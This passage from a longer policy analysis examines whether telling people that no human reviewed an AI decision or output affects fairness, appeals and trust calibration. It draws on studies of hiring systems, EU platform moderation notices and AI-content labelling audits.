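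However, a brief or occasional review is still a review. To settle the matter, an experiment would need to tell some people that someone approved their case without examining it. It would also need to let another group believe that a person had considered their case before telling them otherwise, because they might resent the deception more than the automation. Without such an experiment, we can't say whether an honest description of the hiring manager's click would satisfy candidates as much as the description "brief review" does.

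People's reasons for preferring human decision-makers suggest that they would lose that preference if they learned that no human had reviewed their case. In Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, the advantage of human judges seemed to rest more on beliefs that the judges were accurate and considered the case thoroughly than on whether they understood the litigant. A job candidate who learns that the hiring manager never read the application has no reason to hold either belief. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, by contrast, expected accuracy largely explained why people liked the most careful arrangement but almost none of their dislike of full automation. Some people may therefore want a human involved regardless of what that human contributes.

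Job seekers also seem to prefer having a human involved in hiring even when that person never sees the applications the AI rejects. Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 Americans looking for work to choose between two hiring systems eight times, with the systems' features varied at random. Participants were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system in which the AI made suggestions and a human decided than one in which the AI decided alone. When the AI screened applicants first and a human saw only those who passed, the advantage over AI alone was still 25.7 points.

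By comparison, cutting wrongful rejections from 30% of qualified applicants to 10% made a system 28.5 points more likely to be chosen. An employer could therefore gain about as much goodwill by putting a human somewhere in the process as by preventing two-thirds of its wrongful rejections. The choices were hypothetical and made by people recruited online, but they show why an employer might keep a nominal human review that catches no errors.

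Fairness ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a deployer should disclose. If candidates rate a nominal step highly because they overestimate what the manager does, a lower rating after disclosure may be more accurate. Deployers have honest ways to keep candidates' goodwill, such as explaining decisions and offering human re-review. In an experiment with 4,250 participants, Henning and Langenbach's *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap* found that giving reasons made public decisions seem fairer whether a human or a machine had made them. Wang and colleagues found that a meaningful explanation made a hiring system 12.8 points more likely to be chosen, and a right to human re-review after rejection made it 15.6 points more likely. Neither feature alone made up for the absence of a human decision-maker, but together they came close.

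All this evidence comes from a narrow range of countries. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies. Of these, 23 used data from the United States, five from the UK, the Netherlands or Germany, and one each from South Korea and China. The rest covered several countries or didn't name one.

### Whether people challenge it

People are probably more likely to contest a decision if they think the procedure was unfair. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite older procedural justice research in which perceived fairness could affect whether people accepted or contested a decision. Telling people that no one reviewed their case might therefore lead to more appeals if it makes a rejection seem less fair.

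An experiment with job seekers gives some reason to doubt that people see an appeal mainly as a way to get the human judgement they missed. If they did, the job seekers should have valued a right of appeal most when the AI decided alone. Instead, they valued it slightly less then than when a human was already involved, although that difference disappeared under another statistical method. They also valued it no more when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it rejected 10%. But they were choosing a system in advance, not deciding whether to appeal a rejection, and appeals in the experiment took no time or effort.

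#### Notices from online platforms

The EU already requires notices about automation on a large scale. When an online platform removes a post or makes it harder to find, or suspends an account, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the platform to give the user its reasons. The notice must disclose any use of automated means and explain how to challenge the decision. The DSA's strictest rules apply to the services with the largest audiences, which have included ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox since August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

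Like the general notice that "AI was used", a mention of automated means doesn't tell the user whether a moderator considered the post.

Platforms also send their reasons to a public database, where anyone can follow moderation decisions almost in real time. For each decision, the platform states whether it was fully automated, partly automated or not automated. "Partly automated" can cover both a moderator who studies a flagged post and one who approves every removal the software proposes. The hiring manager's red rejections would also count as partly automated. So even when a platform reports honestly, researchers may not learn whether its moderators review the cases.

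Platforms also fill in their reports differently. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a meeting on 2 December with the largest platforms and national regulators, where participants discussed data quality and inconsistencies in how platforms apply the reporting rules. If one platform counts a decision as automated only when no employee could have intervened, and another does so whenever software made the first assessment, their automation figures can't be compared.

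With reliable data, researchers could compare how often users appeal automated and human decisions, and how often they win. They would have to compare similar cases, because platforms probably automate the removal of obvious spam and leave disputed political posts to people. Spammers have little reason to appeal, so a low appeal rate for automated decisions could reflect the kind of post rather than users' response to the notice.

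A notice also does little for users who can't find the complaint form. The European Commission raised concerns in October 2025 about how Facebook and Instagram handled reports and complaints. Its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* announced on 30 November 2026 that Meta, which owns both, had four months to make the procedures easier to use. Reporting illegal content had taken 11 to 20 clicks and will take two, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Those figures are for reporting other people's posts, not for appeals, but a 20-step appeal form would presumably put people off too.

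#### People who never appeal

Deployers may expect low appeal rates. The health insurer Cigna, for example, estimated a rate of about 5% for one system, which should not be taken as the rate for US health insurance as a whole.

Most decisions can be wrong even when few people appeal. The Michigan unemployment agency eventually reversed roughly 44,000 fraud findings that no one had appealed. Many of the people accused faced serious penalties and had good grounds to appeal. A sentence telling them that no one had reviewed their case might have prompted some of them to do so.

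### Whether a challenge corrects the error

An appeal corrects an error only if the person who hears it reviews the case afresh. Nick van Terheyden lost his appeal to a second Cigna doctor and won only when he appealed to an outside reviewer. Lyons and colleagues report that people consider an appeal fairer when someone other than the original decision-maker hears it. They cite a study in which social media users complained that they got no clear instructions, no reply and no access to a human.

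Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users whose complaint to a platform fails can take the dispute to one of eleven certified outside bodies. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, say that all eleven are currently free to users because the platform pays the fees regardless of who wins. They worry that the fee structure now rewards these bodies for handling many cases instead of handling them well, and they want researchers to study the effect. They also expect outside appeals to remain a small fraction of those made to the platforms.

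*Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, has found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases, including both posts that platforms should have removed and posts they should have left up. So outside review finds mistakes that the platforms' own processes left uncorrected. But the count doesn't give a reversal rate or separate automated decisions from human ones.

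Reversal rates are easy to misread as error rates. The two match only if the people who appeal are typical of everyone who was denied, and they probably have stronger cases than average. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal and 40 of them win. The reversal rate is 80%. If the appeals were decided correctly, at least 40 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, or 4%. The 950 denials that no one appealed could all have been right or all wrong, so the true error rate could be anything from 4% to 99%.

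### When disclosure leaves fewer errors

Whether disclosure does more good than a weak approval step depends on four quantities:

- *c* is the share of errors that the approval step catches.
- *s* is the chance that an appeal succeeds when the decision really was wrong. This differs from the reversal rate, which also counts appeals against correct decisions.
- *N* is the share of wrongly treated people who appeal when they believe that someone reviewed their case.
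- *L* is the share who appeal when they know that no one did.

If the employer keeps the approval step and says that a manager reviewed every case, a share 1 − *c* of the errors gets past the manager. Appeals then correct a share *Ns* of those, which leaves (1 − *c*)(1 − *Ns*) of the original errors. If the employer drops the step and discloses, all the errors take effect and appeals correct a share *Ls*, which leaves 1 − *Ls*. Disclosure therefore leaves fewer errors when

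1 − *Ls* < (1 − *c*)(1 − *Ns*)

or, solving for *L*,

*L* > *c*/*s* + *N*(1 − *c*)

The term *c*/*s* is the rate of extra appeals needed to correct as many errors as the manager would have caught. The other term covers appeals people would have made anyway.

For illustration, let *c* be 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that paid testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. Let *s* be 80% and *N* be 5%, as Cigna expected. Then *L* must exceed 0.17 + 0.043, or about 21%, so disclosure would have to make wrongly rejected candidates more than four times as likely to appeal. None of the fairness experiments above measured appeals, so they provide no direct evidence of an effect that large.

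The threshold depends heavily on what share of errors the manager catches. If the manager catches only 1%, which may be realistic for the red candidates, *L* has to exceed only about 6%. If the manager catches 44%, as the experts who rated teaching videos did, *L* has to exceed 58%. If the manager catches a larger share of errors than appeals could correct, disclosure can't be the better option even if everyone appeals.

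All this assumes that the employer drops the approval step when it starts to disclose. If it keeps the step and admits how little the manager does, *c* applies in both cases and cancels out. Disclosure then leaves fewer errors whenever *L* is greater than *N*, even if appeals rise only slightly.

#### An easier way to appeal

Suppose the employer now adds a button to its rejection email that lets applicants have a person read their application in full. The table uses made-up appeal rates to show what might happen to 100 wrongful rejections if *c* is 13.6% and *s* is 80%.

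| What the employer does | Wrongly rejected candidates who appeal | Errors left, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the click, says a manager reviewed the case, no button | 5% | 83 |
| Drops the click and discloses, no button | 8% | 94 |
| Drops the click, discloses and adds the button | 30% | 76 |
| Keeps the click, says a manager reviewed the case and adds the button | 20% | 73 |
| Keeps the click, discloses and adds the button | 30% | 66 |

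In this example, a bare notice leaves more errors in place, because the few extra appeals correct fewer errors than the manager caught. Disclosure with the button leaves fewer errors than the employer's original practice, but most of the improvement comes from the button. An employer that added the button while still claiming that a manager had reviewed every case would leave slightly fewer errors than one that disclosed and dropped the click. Supporters of disclosure would need other arguments against that employer, such as the candidates' interest in knowing the truth.

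The button also raises the threshold for disclosure. If 20% of wrongly rejected candidates would use it while believing a manager had read their application, *L* has to exceed 34% instead of 21%. So a trial that introduces the notice and the button together can't show how much the notice contributed.

#### What the rule leaves out

The rule gives all errors equal weight and leaves out delay. An error that a manager catches never reaches the candidate, while correcting one on appeal may take weeks, and the employer may have filled the job by then. Including this difference would strengthen the case for the approval step. The rule also leaves out correct decisions that the manager wrongly changes, and including those would weaken the case.

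This calculation assumes that appeals succeed equally often with and without disclosure. Disclosure might raise the success rate, because the person hearing the appeal would know that no colleague had examined the case. It might lower the rate if the number of appeals overwhelms the staff. If *s* fell from 80% to 50% after disclosure, *L* would have to exceed 34%.

That risk is real, because reviewing an appeal takes much longer than clicking to confirm a rejection. In the earlier example of 9,400 unread rejections, if correctly rejected candidates appeal as often as the others, about 2,000 people would appeal at the 21% threshold. Reading their applications for ten minutes each would take about 330 hours. Under the old arrangement, the clicks took 26 hours, and appeals from 5% of candidates would take another 78. An employer that moved only the 26 hours into appeals would soon have a backlog,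 or its staff would rush through appeals as the manager had rushed through applications.

If the employer spent the 26 hours on random checks instead, the result would hardly change, because the checks would cover only 156 of the 9,400 applications (1.7%). If the careful reader caught 80% of the errors in those applications, the threshold for *L* would fall only from about 21% to 20%.

An employer could measure the effect of the notice on its own candidates. It would send half the rejected candidates a letter saying that no one read their application and the other half a letter that doesn't mention review. Both letters would have the same appeal button. The employer could then compare the numbers of successful appeals without knowing in advance which rejections were wrong. If 300 of the 9,400 rejections were wrong and the notice raised the appeal rate among wrongly rejected candidates from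 5% to 21%, the employer would expect about 25 successful appeals from the group that got the notice and about 6 from the other.

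## Whether disclosure helps users trust the right outputs

A rejected candidate who learns that no one read the application has to decide whether to challenge the result. A user who asks an AI system to summarise a lease or prepare an expense report has to decide whether to check the work before acting on it. Telling this user that no person reviewed the work is useful if the user then catches more mistakes without wasting much time checking work that was fine.

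Disclosure helps users trust the right outputs if it improves trust calibration, which is how closely a person's trust in an output matches its actual reliability. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) describes disclosure as one tool for calibrating trust. But the experiments it reviews mainly measured whether disclosure lowered trust, including trust in the person who disclosed.

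### Trusting correct outputs and wrong ones

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. Users can say they distrust a tool and still do what it recommends. One measure of reliance is the weight a person gives to advice. If a user first estimates 100, sees the system's estimate of 140 and moves to 130, the weight is 0.75 because the user moved three-quarters of the way. Well-calibrated users give good advice a high weight and bad advice a low one.

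An experiment can measure calibration only if some of the outputs are wrong. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* describes such a design, in which each participant reads either correct or incorrect health information from an AI system and rates how much they trust it.

Suppose a user receives 100 outputs, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. The table compares a label that makes the user 10 percentage points less likely to accept any given output with one that affects only the user's acceptance of wrong outputs.

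| | Correct outputs accepted, of 80 | Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | Difference in acceptance rates | Outputs misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 72 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 30 points | 20 |
| Label that lowers trust in everything | 64 (80%) | 10 (50%) | 30 points | 26 |
| Label that lowers trust in wrong outputs only | 72 (90%) | 6 (30%) | 60 points | 14 |

A label that lowers trust in every output doesn't help the user tell right from wrong. If two in ten outputs are wrong, a user who discards all ten loses eight correct outputs to avoid two wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong output does more than four times as much harm as discarding a correct one. The trade gets worse as the system improves, and at an error rate of 5% the user would lose 19 correct outputs for each wrong one avoided. A user who checks doubtful outputs instead of discarding them loses only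 time, but still spends most of it on outputs that were correct.

### Experiments with "AI-generated" labels

The ordinary "AI-generated" label seems to lower trust in true and false content alike. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the UK. In the first, the label lowered ratings of headlines by 2.7% of the scale, and by about as much for true headlines as for false ones. Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones on a six-point scale, and a similar drop in both would leave that gap about the same.

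For comparison, Altay and Gilardi also labeled the false headlines "false". Accuracy ratings of those headlines fell by 0.58 points, while ratings of the true headlines didn't change significantly, so the gap between the two grew by nearly half. This label can be used only after someone has determined which headlines are false.

In a 2024 experiment in China, warning readers that posts were AI-generated made them worse at telling accurate posts from false ones. The 433 participants rated the credibility of eight science posts written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in the style of the social media platform Weibo. Half the posts were accurate, and half repeated debunked rumours about food and health. The warning, in red, appeared on some posts at random. It lowered the credibility ratings of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised those of false posts.

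The researchers suggest that Chinese readers see AI as objective, which makes a false claim sound factual, but also as cold, which makes a good explanation less convincing. A simpler possibility, which the experiment didn't test, is that the warning made readers less sure of their own judgement and pulled their ratings towards the middle of the scale. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that scored above 3.5 in a pilot and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so ratings that drifted towards 3 would fall for the accurate posts and rise for the false ones. The experiment used only eight posts, so the particular rumours may also have affected the result.

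Other experiments measured whether labels change people's opinions. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants saw a label saying an expert AI model wrote it, some saw a label saying a human policy expert wrote it, and some saw no label. The messages raised support by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label (margin of error about 1.8 points). It also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

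*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment on a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which represents the public better than the online volunteers in most such research. Participants read a news article about universal basic income, and half saw a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 4.1% of the scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on concern about online misinformation.

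In both experiments, an AI label hardly changed what people thought of a policy, but the results differed on perceived accuracy. The wording may explain part of the difference, since an "expert AI model" sounds more reliable than ChatGPT. Familiarity may also explain some of it. About half the British respondents who answered a question about generative AI had heard little or nothing about it, and people who first read a short explanation of the technology penalised the labelled article less. All four teams collected their data in 2023 or 2024, so the penalties could well be smaller now.

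Neither the British nor the American experiment could test calibration, because Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages and Wang and colleagues had no false version of their article. Readers who ignored a label on a sound message may have judged the message correctly.

### Labels that mention a person

A no-review disclosure describes human involvement, which readers already make assumptions about. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. The label had no significant effect on participants told that AI had only polished a journalist's text, or had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. Participants told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article reacted about as strongly as those who saw the label without an explanation.

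Readers who see "AI-generated" therefore already seem to assume that journalists were barely involved, so adding "and no one reviewed it" would probably change little for them. That addition should matter more where readers assume a human was involved, as they may with messages from a doctor. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, asked 1,455 members of a hospital system's patient panel to rate replies to patients' questions. Satisfaction was about the same whether a reply carried a clinician's name or no label, and lower by 0.13 points out of five when the label named AI as the author.

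#### When a doctor or an editor has checked the text

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,280 people read the same answers to medical questions, on subjects such as giving up smoking. Depending on the label, they believed the answers came from a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a chatbot whose text a doctor had revised and supplemented.

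People trusted the chatbot's advice no more when it was labelled as involving a doctor. In the first experiment, they rated both kinds of AI advice as less reliable than the doctor's, by 0.28 standard deviations for AI alone and 0.29 for AI with a doctor. In the second, they were also less willing to follow either kind. A doctor had in fact edited and checked all the answers, so participants gave no credit for a review that had really taken place. Because every answer was medically sound, the experiments can't show whether a review label would make people accept bad advice.

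People answer differently when asked directly. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about clinical trial documents, patients trusted humans working alone most and AI working without human involvement least. Survey respondents can compare the arrangements, but each participant in the medical experiments saw only one label. Most users are like those participants, because they see a notice on the output in front of them and have nothing to compare it to.

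In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested short and detailed disclosures on news articles. The short version was one line about the use of AI. The detailed version listed what AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. Trust in lifestyle articles averaged 9.2 out of 15 with the detailed version and 9.9 with no disclosure, while trust in political articles hardly changed.

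Participants could also spend tokens to see an article's source. They did so for 31% of articles with no disclosure, 42% with a one-line disclosure and 46% with a detailed one. This is weak evidence that disclosure increases checking, because only 34 people's results counted, everyone read the articles without disclosures first, and participants often said they had looked up a source because the topic interested them. The detailed disclosure also differed from the short one in many ways, so no one can tell what effect its mention of human editors had.

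#### Crediting a human with the work

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) reports the more worrying finding for a deployer that exaggerates human involvement. In the study, 505 Americans rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no label. Sound comments received similar ratings under all the labels, averaging 3.84 out of 5, but ratings of the fallacious ones varied a great deal.

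| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments | Approximate gap below sound comments |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 | 0.5 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 0.5 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 1.2 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 | 1.3 |
| No label | 2.40 | 1.4 |

People were no better at spotting bad arguments when the comments were labelled as AI-written than when they were unlabelled, and they were much worse at it when the label credited a human. Those who saw the two human-led labels finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28. Participants took "AI with human assistance" to mean that a person had refined the AI's ideas, which is close to what a reviewer does. They were nearly as alert with that label as with "written by AI".

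If this holds more widely, a no-review disclosure would help mostly by removing a false claim of human judgement, and the words "no one reviewed this" might add little. But the effect, almost a full point out of five, is suspiciously large compared with the roughly 0.2 points out of six that labels on headlines moved ratings. It also fits poorly with the patients' ratings, which were the same with a clinician's name as with no label. The labels in this experiment also described who wrote a comment, not who approved it, so testing whether the result applies to disclosure would require repeating the experiment with claims about review.

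### How far trust ought to fall

Suppose an AI system gets 5% of its outputs wrong and a nominal approver catches 13.6% of those errors, the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers caught. Approval then cuts the error rate to 4.3%. A well-informed reader who learns that no one reviewed an output should lower their confidence in it by only 0.7 percentage points, from 95.7% to 95%.

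The label on headlines lowered ratings by 2.7% of the scale, and the one on the British article lowered perceived accuracy by 4.1%. Those drops are about four to six times as large. The comparison is rough, because a rating is not a probability and the labels disclosed AI authorship rather than a missing review. Still, it suggests that people could easily react more strongly than the loss of a nominal approval step warrants.

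Whether that would be an overreaction depends on what they believed before. Many readers will have imagined a careful reviewer. The last column below is for a hypothetical careful reviewer who catches 60% of errors, about the same share as participants caught in Yan's experiment with plain-language prompts.

| Error rate with no review | With nominal approval | With the careful review a reader may imagine |
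|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 2% |
| 30% | 25.9% | 12% |

If the error rate is 5%, a reader who assumed careful review should lose three percentage points of confidence on learning that there was no substantive review. That is more than four times the drop for a reader who already knew the approval step achieved little. A strong reaction to disclosure can therefore be a reasonable correction.

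The table also shows that an unreviewed output from a system that is wrong 1% of the time is much safer than a carefully reviewed one from a system that is wrong 30% of the time. A reader who learns only that no one reviewed an output can't tell which row applies.

Users differ widely in how much they trust AI output that no one has reviewed. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), people who had tried an AI system for reviewing research literature rated how far they would trust its summaries without additional human checking. Their answers averaged 3.02 out of 5 and were spread across the scale. Since all were rating the same system, many of them must have trusted it too much or too little, unless they had very different uses in mind.

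### Information that helps users find the errors

Akpinar and colleagues note that explanations and other kinds of transparency can strengthen trust but have had mixed effects on whether people rely on the right outputs. Information is more likely to help people decide which outputs to rely on if it differs between good and bad outputs, or at least between good and bad systems.

#### Measured error rates

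An error rate helps users decide how carefully to check a system's outputs. People respond to claims about accuracy. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, respondents chose between a human doctor and an AI clinic. The odds of choosing the clinic were 1.48 times as high if their doctor told them that studies had proved its AI more accurate than specialists. That would move a group from 45% choosing AI to about 55%. But the odds also rose, by a factor of 1.25, when the doctor just recommended the AI clinic and had an appointment ready. Respondents had no way to check either statement, so a false claim of accuracy would presumably have worked as well as a true one.

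As the AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* showed, a false error rate can lead to too little checking, so a published rate needs enough detail for others to question it. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) designed a system that helps social media users judge images, partly with an automatic AI detector. One design goal is to show users the detector's measured accuracy and error rates, the conditions it was tested under, and how it tends to fail.

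An average error rate can still mislead a user whose case is unusual. A tool that misreads 2% of leases overall might misread a third of handwritten ones.

#### Known kinds of failure

A warning about a particular weakness seems more useful than a general one, but in the best test of this idea, the specific warning changed how people saw the chatbot without changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some people saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong.

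This warning was accurate, and people who saw it rated the chatbot as less trustworthy and less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The warning reduced trust without reducing reliance, much as the students in Cain's experiment still followed a number after reading a warning about it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them.

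The warning also gave people nothing specific to check. Someone who learns that a chatbot flatters people can't look up whether they were unfair to their sister. Warnings about errors that users can check will probably do more good, although the chatbot experiment didn't test them. For example, a user who learns that a tool often gets dates wrong can compare the dates in a lease summary with those in the lease.

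General disclaimers look even weaker. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a disclaimer didn't significantly change trust in AI-generated information. An "inoculation" message lowered trust in AI-generated information generally, which doesn't help people pick out the false claims.

#### What users can check for themselves

Even a user who takes a notice seriously may be unable to find the mistake. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had doctors grade answers from an earlier language model and showed a selection to people without medical training. The doctors judged 44% of the original 150 answers low in accuracy. Lay readers rated inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as answers written by doctors, and many said they would follow them. A notice telling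 these readers to check carefully would have helped little unless they also had a reliable source to check against.

Users who try harder to judge an output may fall back on common sense. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, gave 1,502 Americans health advice attributed to a nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the human nurse more credible than either AI source, but whether the advice sounded intuitive mattered about as much as who gave it, and sometimes more. The counterintuitive advice was also accurate, so readers who rated it lower were mistaken. If a no-review notice made users more suspicious, they might start by rejecting advice that was correct but surprising.

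A link to a page written by specialists, or an easy way to ask a nurse, would therefore do more than a stronger warning to help users judge how much to trust a medical answer.

#### Confidence in the individual case

A deployer can also mark the outputs that are most likely to be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the system marks 100 as uncertain, including 35 of the wrong ones. The error rate is then 35% among the marked outputs and about 1.7% among the other 900. A user who has time to check 100 outputs, and who catches every error in them, would find 35 errors by checking the marked ones and about five by choosing at random. Putting a notice on all 1,000 outputs that no one had reviewed them would not help the user choose which to check.

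This depends on how well the marks track real errors. If the system marked outputs at random, the user would again find five errors, and might have stopped worrying about the other 900 outputs. Even with good marks, 15 errors remain among those 900. The deployer can test the marks by having someone check a random sample of marked and unmarked outputs, and should also compare the results with the system's stated confidence. If the stated confidence for a group of answers is 90% but only 70% of them are right, users who believe the figure will trust those answers too much.

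### What to put in the notice

The statement that no one reviewed an output is still worth including, because many users will otherwise assume that someone did. To help users decide what to trust, the deployer should add how often outputs of this kind turn out to be wrong, what usually goes wrong, and which parts of this particular output are doubtful. An invented notice to someone who asked for a summary of a lease might read:

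> An AI system wrote this summary. No person has checked it. It could not read the handwriting on page 4 of your lease, so look up the deposit there before you sign. In our March test, 6 of 200 summaries contained a wrong date or amount. [How we tested it]

In the experiment on news disclosures, six of the 40 participants didn't notice or read at least one disclosure, although they had been instructed to. About two-thirds of the rest preferred the detailed version, and 15 people suggested a short notice with more detail for those who want it. A disclosure should therefore put the fact that most affects what the user does next, here the handwriting on page 4, near the top, and put the method of testing behind a link.

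The notice should give the sample size, since the true rate here could be from about 1% to 6%. The deployer should measure the rate on the outputs that users receive. If managers nominally approve the summaries first, the deployer should measure the rate after approval, so that it includes any benefit from their approval.

A rejected job candidate needs a different figure, because they are deciding whether to ask for a person to read their application. The employer could write that a recruiter later read 300 of the applications rejected last year without human review and would have interviewed nine of those candidates. A deployer that has never run such a test should write, "We have not measured how often this system is wrong." Users can then treat the system's outputs more cautiously than those of a system with a good record.

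## How labels for AI-generated content have worked

A notice like the one on the lease summary helps only if deployers attach it to the outputs it describes. The largest trial of such labelling so far has been on AI-generated images, videos and text. Technology companies have tagged billions of AI files, and the EU and China now require labels by law. Most of these labels describe how the content was made, but not whether a person checked it. However, the EU and California both don't require a label if a person has checked the content, so their rules are a close precedent for labelling decisions.

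### How content gets its label

A platform can learn that a post is AI-generated from the person who posts it, from a tag the AI tool put in the file, or from software that recognises AI content.

Most social media platforms rely on users to label their own AI-generated content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker et al., 2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn among those that require users to declare realistic synthetic content that could mislead viewers. Only the user may know that AI wrote a first draft or changed a face, so self-declaration can supply details that software could not find. It fails when users benefit from not disclosing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) describes a study that ran an AI detector on 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon. Some books with substantial AI text sold well enough to take top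 places from other books, and none of those books carried a disclosure.

Some AI tools tag their output automatically, so the label doesn't depend on the user's honesty. Under the C2PA standard, which several technology companies support, an AI tool adds a cryptographically signed record to each file, naming the tool and listing later edits. But a screenshot of an image doesn't contain the record, and platforms that don't support the standard may strip it out. Platforms also look for different tags. Meta's image generator uses a tag from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The IPTC reports that Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-generated when LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. A watermark hidden in an image's pixels is more likely to survive a screenshot, but only someone with the right detector can read it.

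Software that recognises AI content without a tag works well on easy cases. The research group Epoch AI tested three leading text detectors in 2026, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they were almost flawless on text from simple prompts. When a model imitated a particular author's style, up to one AI text in five went undetected. Epoch AI did not test other ways of evading detection, such as editing the text by hand or running it through a paraphrasing tool. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that seven AI providers seemed to have no public detection tool, although new laws required one. Among the providers that had one, only one company's tool identified all the test images made by that company's own AI.

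A label can also be accurate and still mislead. In 2024 Meta labelled photographs "Made with AI" if their metadata showed that someone had used an AI tool on them. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs that they had only retouched. According to Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan's *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Meta then switched to "AI info", a general label that links to further details. The new wording is fairer to photographers because it doesn't imply that AI made the whole image. But it applies to both retouched and AI-generated portraits, so viewers can't tell from the label which they are looking at.

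### How much gets labelled

Indicator has tested the platforms twice by posting AI-generated content and counting how many posts were labelled. In the first audit, in October 2025, five platforms labelled only 169 of 516 posts. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled videos from its in-app tool but no other AI videos.

When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, every platform except Instagram had improved. Results still depended on the tool that made the file, the device used to upload it and where it appeared.

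We can work out what a missing label tells a viewer. If *a* is the share of posts that are AI-generated and *c* is the share of those that the platform labels, and it never labels a genuine post by mistake, then the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-generated is

*a*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ac*)

The last column below assumes that one post in five is AI-generated.

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI-generated |
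|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% | 8% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 11% |
| TikTok | About a third | 14% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 18% |

On Instagram, a viewer who sees no label should therefore lower their estimate only from 20% to 18%.

Indicator chose what to post, so its figures may not match what people see in their feeds. AI Forensics, a research group, looked at posts that appeared in search results in 2025 and found a similar pattern. TikTok had labelled about half of the posts with AI imagery. Instagram had labelled 23%, but only 13 of its posts had AI imagery.

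#### Newspapers

Newspapers can label AI-generated content more easily than platforms can, because they know how they produced an article. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the detector Pangram on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. About 9% were partly or fully AI-generated, with higher rates at smaller local papers. According to the trade publication Press Gazette, the share was 27.7% among weather articles and 4.3% among articles about war.

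The researchers then read 100 of the articles that Pangram had flagged, and five disclosed the use of AI. With a sample that small, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. False alarms are unlikely to explain the result, because Pangram's makers say that it wrongly flags about 0.001% of news articles, which would be two in the whole collection. If 9% of articles use AI and 5% of those disclose it, the formula above gives an 8.6% chance that an unlabelled article used AI. An American reader therefore learns almost nothing from the absence of a label.

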